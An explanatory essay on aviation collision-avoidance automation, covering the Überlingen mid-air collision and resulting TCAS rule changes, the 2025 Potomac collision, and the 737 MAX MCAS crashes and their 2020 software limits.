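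The controller was covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so he did not have the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main phone lines were off and the backup had a fault, so he lost time trying to call another airport about a delayed Airbus.

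The table follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:33:18 | The crew notice an aircraft on the TCAS display, about 50 km away | | |
| 21:33:24 | | | A controller in Karlsruhe gets an alert and cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:34:30 | | The copilot hands over control to go to the lavatory | |
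| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb just as the crew begin to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain follows it | |
| 21:35:03 | The crew acknowledge the instruction | | Zurich repeats it |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their TCAS descent by radio | The Zurich controller does not hear them |
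| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and the crews had 36 seconds from the first command. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He thought he had solved the problem and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

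TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew did not follow them, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Here both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and were less than 100 feet apart for much of the time, so neither computer reversed its command, and the collision killed all 71 people on board.

Either crew's choice would have been safe if the other crew had made the same one. If both had followed TCAS and reacted as it assumes pilots will, the aircraft would have passed more than 1,400 feet apart. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller's instruction was late, but it became dangerous only because the Boeing's crew were following TCAS, and neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knew that.

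### Rules that pointed both ways

The BFU blamed the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, and the rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but the warning was in a volume made up mostly of technical specifications. In its operating procedures, ICAO instead told pilots that nothing should prevent them from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict.

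The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent. It prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but it also described TCAS as an additional instrument and correctly following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. A reader could take that to mean that the controller came first, but the designers meant that TCAS was for when air traffic control had already failed.

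The two crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised following TCAS commands in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, so its pilots had trained in a classroom and in a parked aircraft. They also had little experience of using the system because Russia did not require it on domestic flights. The BFU thought they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

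A very similar incident had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when a controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS commanded that aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The first captain followed the controller and the second followed TCAS, so both jets descended. They passed within about 135 metres of each other with 677 people aboard, and a violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 of them. Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision.

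On 1 October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to make pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller said, and ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command to climb or descend even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. In the United States, a controller who learns that a crew is following TCAS must not issue contrary instructions. Until the manoeuvre is over, the controller there is not responsible for keeping that aircraft the standard distance from others.

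Controllers have some information that TCAS lacks, such as their own plans for other traffic and the position of aircraft without transponders. But in the last half-minute before a possible collision, TCAS has better information about the conflicting aircraft. The Zurich controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the two aircraft came more than 4 km closer together in that time. He also had no automatic way of knowing what TCAS had commanded.

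### How often pilots comply

James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that only 13% of pilots' responses in radar data from the Boston area were as prompt and strong as the designers of TCAS assumed. In another 63% the pilots went the right way but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger.

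The FAA was more optimistic in 2011. It wrote that better training and software had greatly reduced the problem, and that people now rarely reported responses in the wrong direction. It also wrote that pilots who did not respond usually had the other aircraft in sight or were approaching parallel runways. Radar is better evidence than reports, since a pilot who goes the wrong way may not notice or may not want to say so. The FAA began collecting radar data more widely in 2008.

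Pilots sometimes disobeyed because of how the commands were designed. They ignored most of the early commands that told a climbing aircraft to descend or a descending one to climb, so designers changed the software to command a smaller correction first when there was time. Other pilots heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. The version approved in 2008 replaced that phrase with "level off, level off". It also made TCAS better at reversing its commands when two aircraft are descending together, as they were at Überlingen.

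FAA studies predicted that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. That benefit depends on pilots responding roughly as the software's designers assumed.

### Why TCAS could not help at Washington

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington in the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). They were about 300 feet above the Potomac, too low for TCAS to give commands. At that height, a command to descend could send an aircraft into the ground, and ordinary traffic near an airport would trigger many unnecessary commands.

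The jet's TCAS could still sound a traffic alert, but its crew were not allowed to manoeuvre on an alert alone, according to NTSB slides (2026). The helicopter had no integrated alerting system. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators thought newer collision avoidance systems could have significantly reduced the risk.

The NTSB's first priority was a simpler warning system, ADS-B In, the position receiver that Homendy wanted Congress to require. In July 2026 the House and Senate still had competing bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). On 7 December four committees reached a final agreement on one of them, the ROTOR Act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026), which would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). Congress was then ready to vote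 (Scripps News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC midair collision*, 2026).

### Why Boeing added software to the 737 MAX

American certification rules require airliners to be designed so that the pilot has to pull harder on the control column as the plane slows below the speed for which it is trimmed. The force must increase by an average of at least one pound for every six knots, and the pilot must need to keep pulling all the way into a stall. Without that resistance, a pilot could easily raise the nose too far by accident.

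The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engine casings produced lift and tipped the nose up, which made the control column too easy to pull back. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

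No law required MCAS by name, so it did not result from an override mandate. Boeing could have changed the aircraft's shape instead, but software was cheaper and kept the MAX similar enough to older 737s that airlines would not have to give their pilots simulator training.

The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed, needed both a steep angle and a high g-force, and could move the tail by only about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed a similar problem at low speed, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. A steep angle alone could now trigger it, and MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors on any flight.

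### Why the crews could not overcome it

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, responded by pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up with a switch on the column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switch. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

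Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that pilots would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the motor that moves the tail will not stop. The remedy is to cut power to the motor and turn the tail with a hand wheel. Boeing also assumed that pilots would start to respond within about four seconds.

There was some basis for this. The night before the crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, eventually cut power to the motor and reached Jakarta safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But MCAS stopped and started, whereas a runaway motor normally keeps running. The crew that crashed also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed and height readings. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, a pilot's most natural reaction, stopped the motor from pushing the nose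 down. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew tried it. They cut power to the motor, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was by then flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

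### The limits set in 2020

The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the tail so far that the pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

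To illustrate the benefit of the second sensor with invented numbers, suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. MCAS would act by mistake that often if it relied on one sensor, but two sensors with independent faults would both read falsely high on only one flight in 10 billion. MCAS would shut itself off when the sensors disagreed, on about one flight in 50,000, which is acceptable because the aircraft is flyable without it. The real improvement is smaller because ice or a maintenance mistake could affect both sensors at once. Comparing two sensors also does not show which one is wrong, and European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source.

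### When pilots should obey

TCAS relies on imperfect data too. Faulty height reports have caused needless commands, but these usually change an airliner's height by a few hundred feet, which is less dangerous than a car braking hard in traffic for no reason. The pilots also fly the manoeuvre themselves and can stop if they are about to hit a mountain.

It makes sense for pilots to obey TCAS because one action is nearly always safe, and because each aircraft's computer takes account of what the other aircraft will be told to do. A pilot who improvises can disrupt the plan for both. With MCAS, the safe response to a doubtful reading was to do nothing, but the original software kept acting. The pilots had better information than the computer because they could see from other instruments and the horizon that the nose was going down.

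The Überlingen collision therefore supports obeying one well-tested command when two crews have to make matching choices within seconds, but it is a poor argument for trusting automation in general.

Better manuals would probably have saved the Tupolev, and the Lion Air crew might also have survived if they had known about MCAS. But the Ethiopian crew knew the procedure and could not turn the trim wheel. The limit on how far MCAS can move the tail is more dependable than training, because it works even for a pilot who has forgotten the training or never understood what the software was doing.
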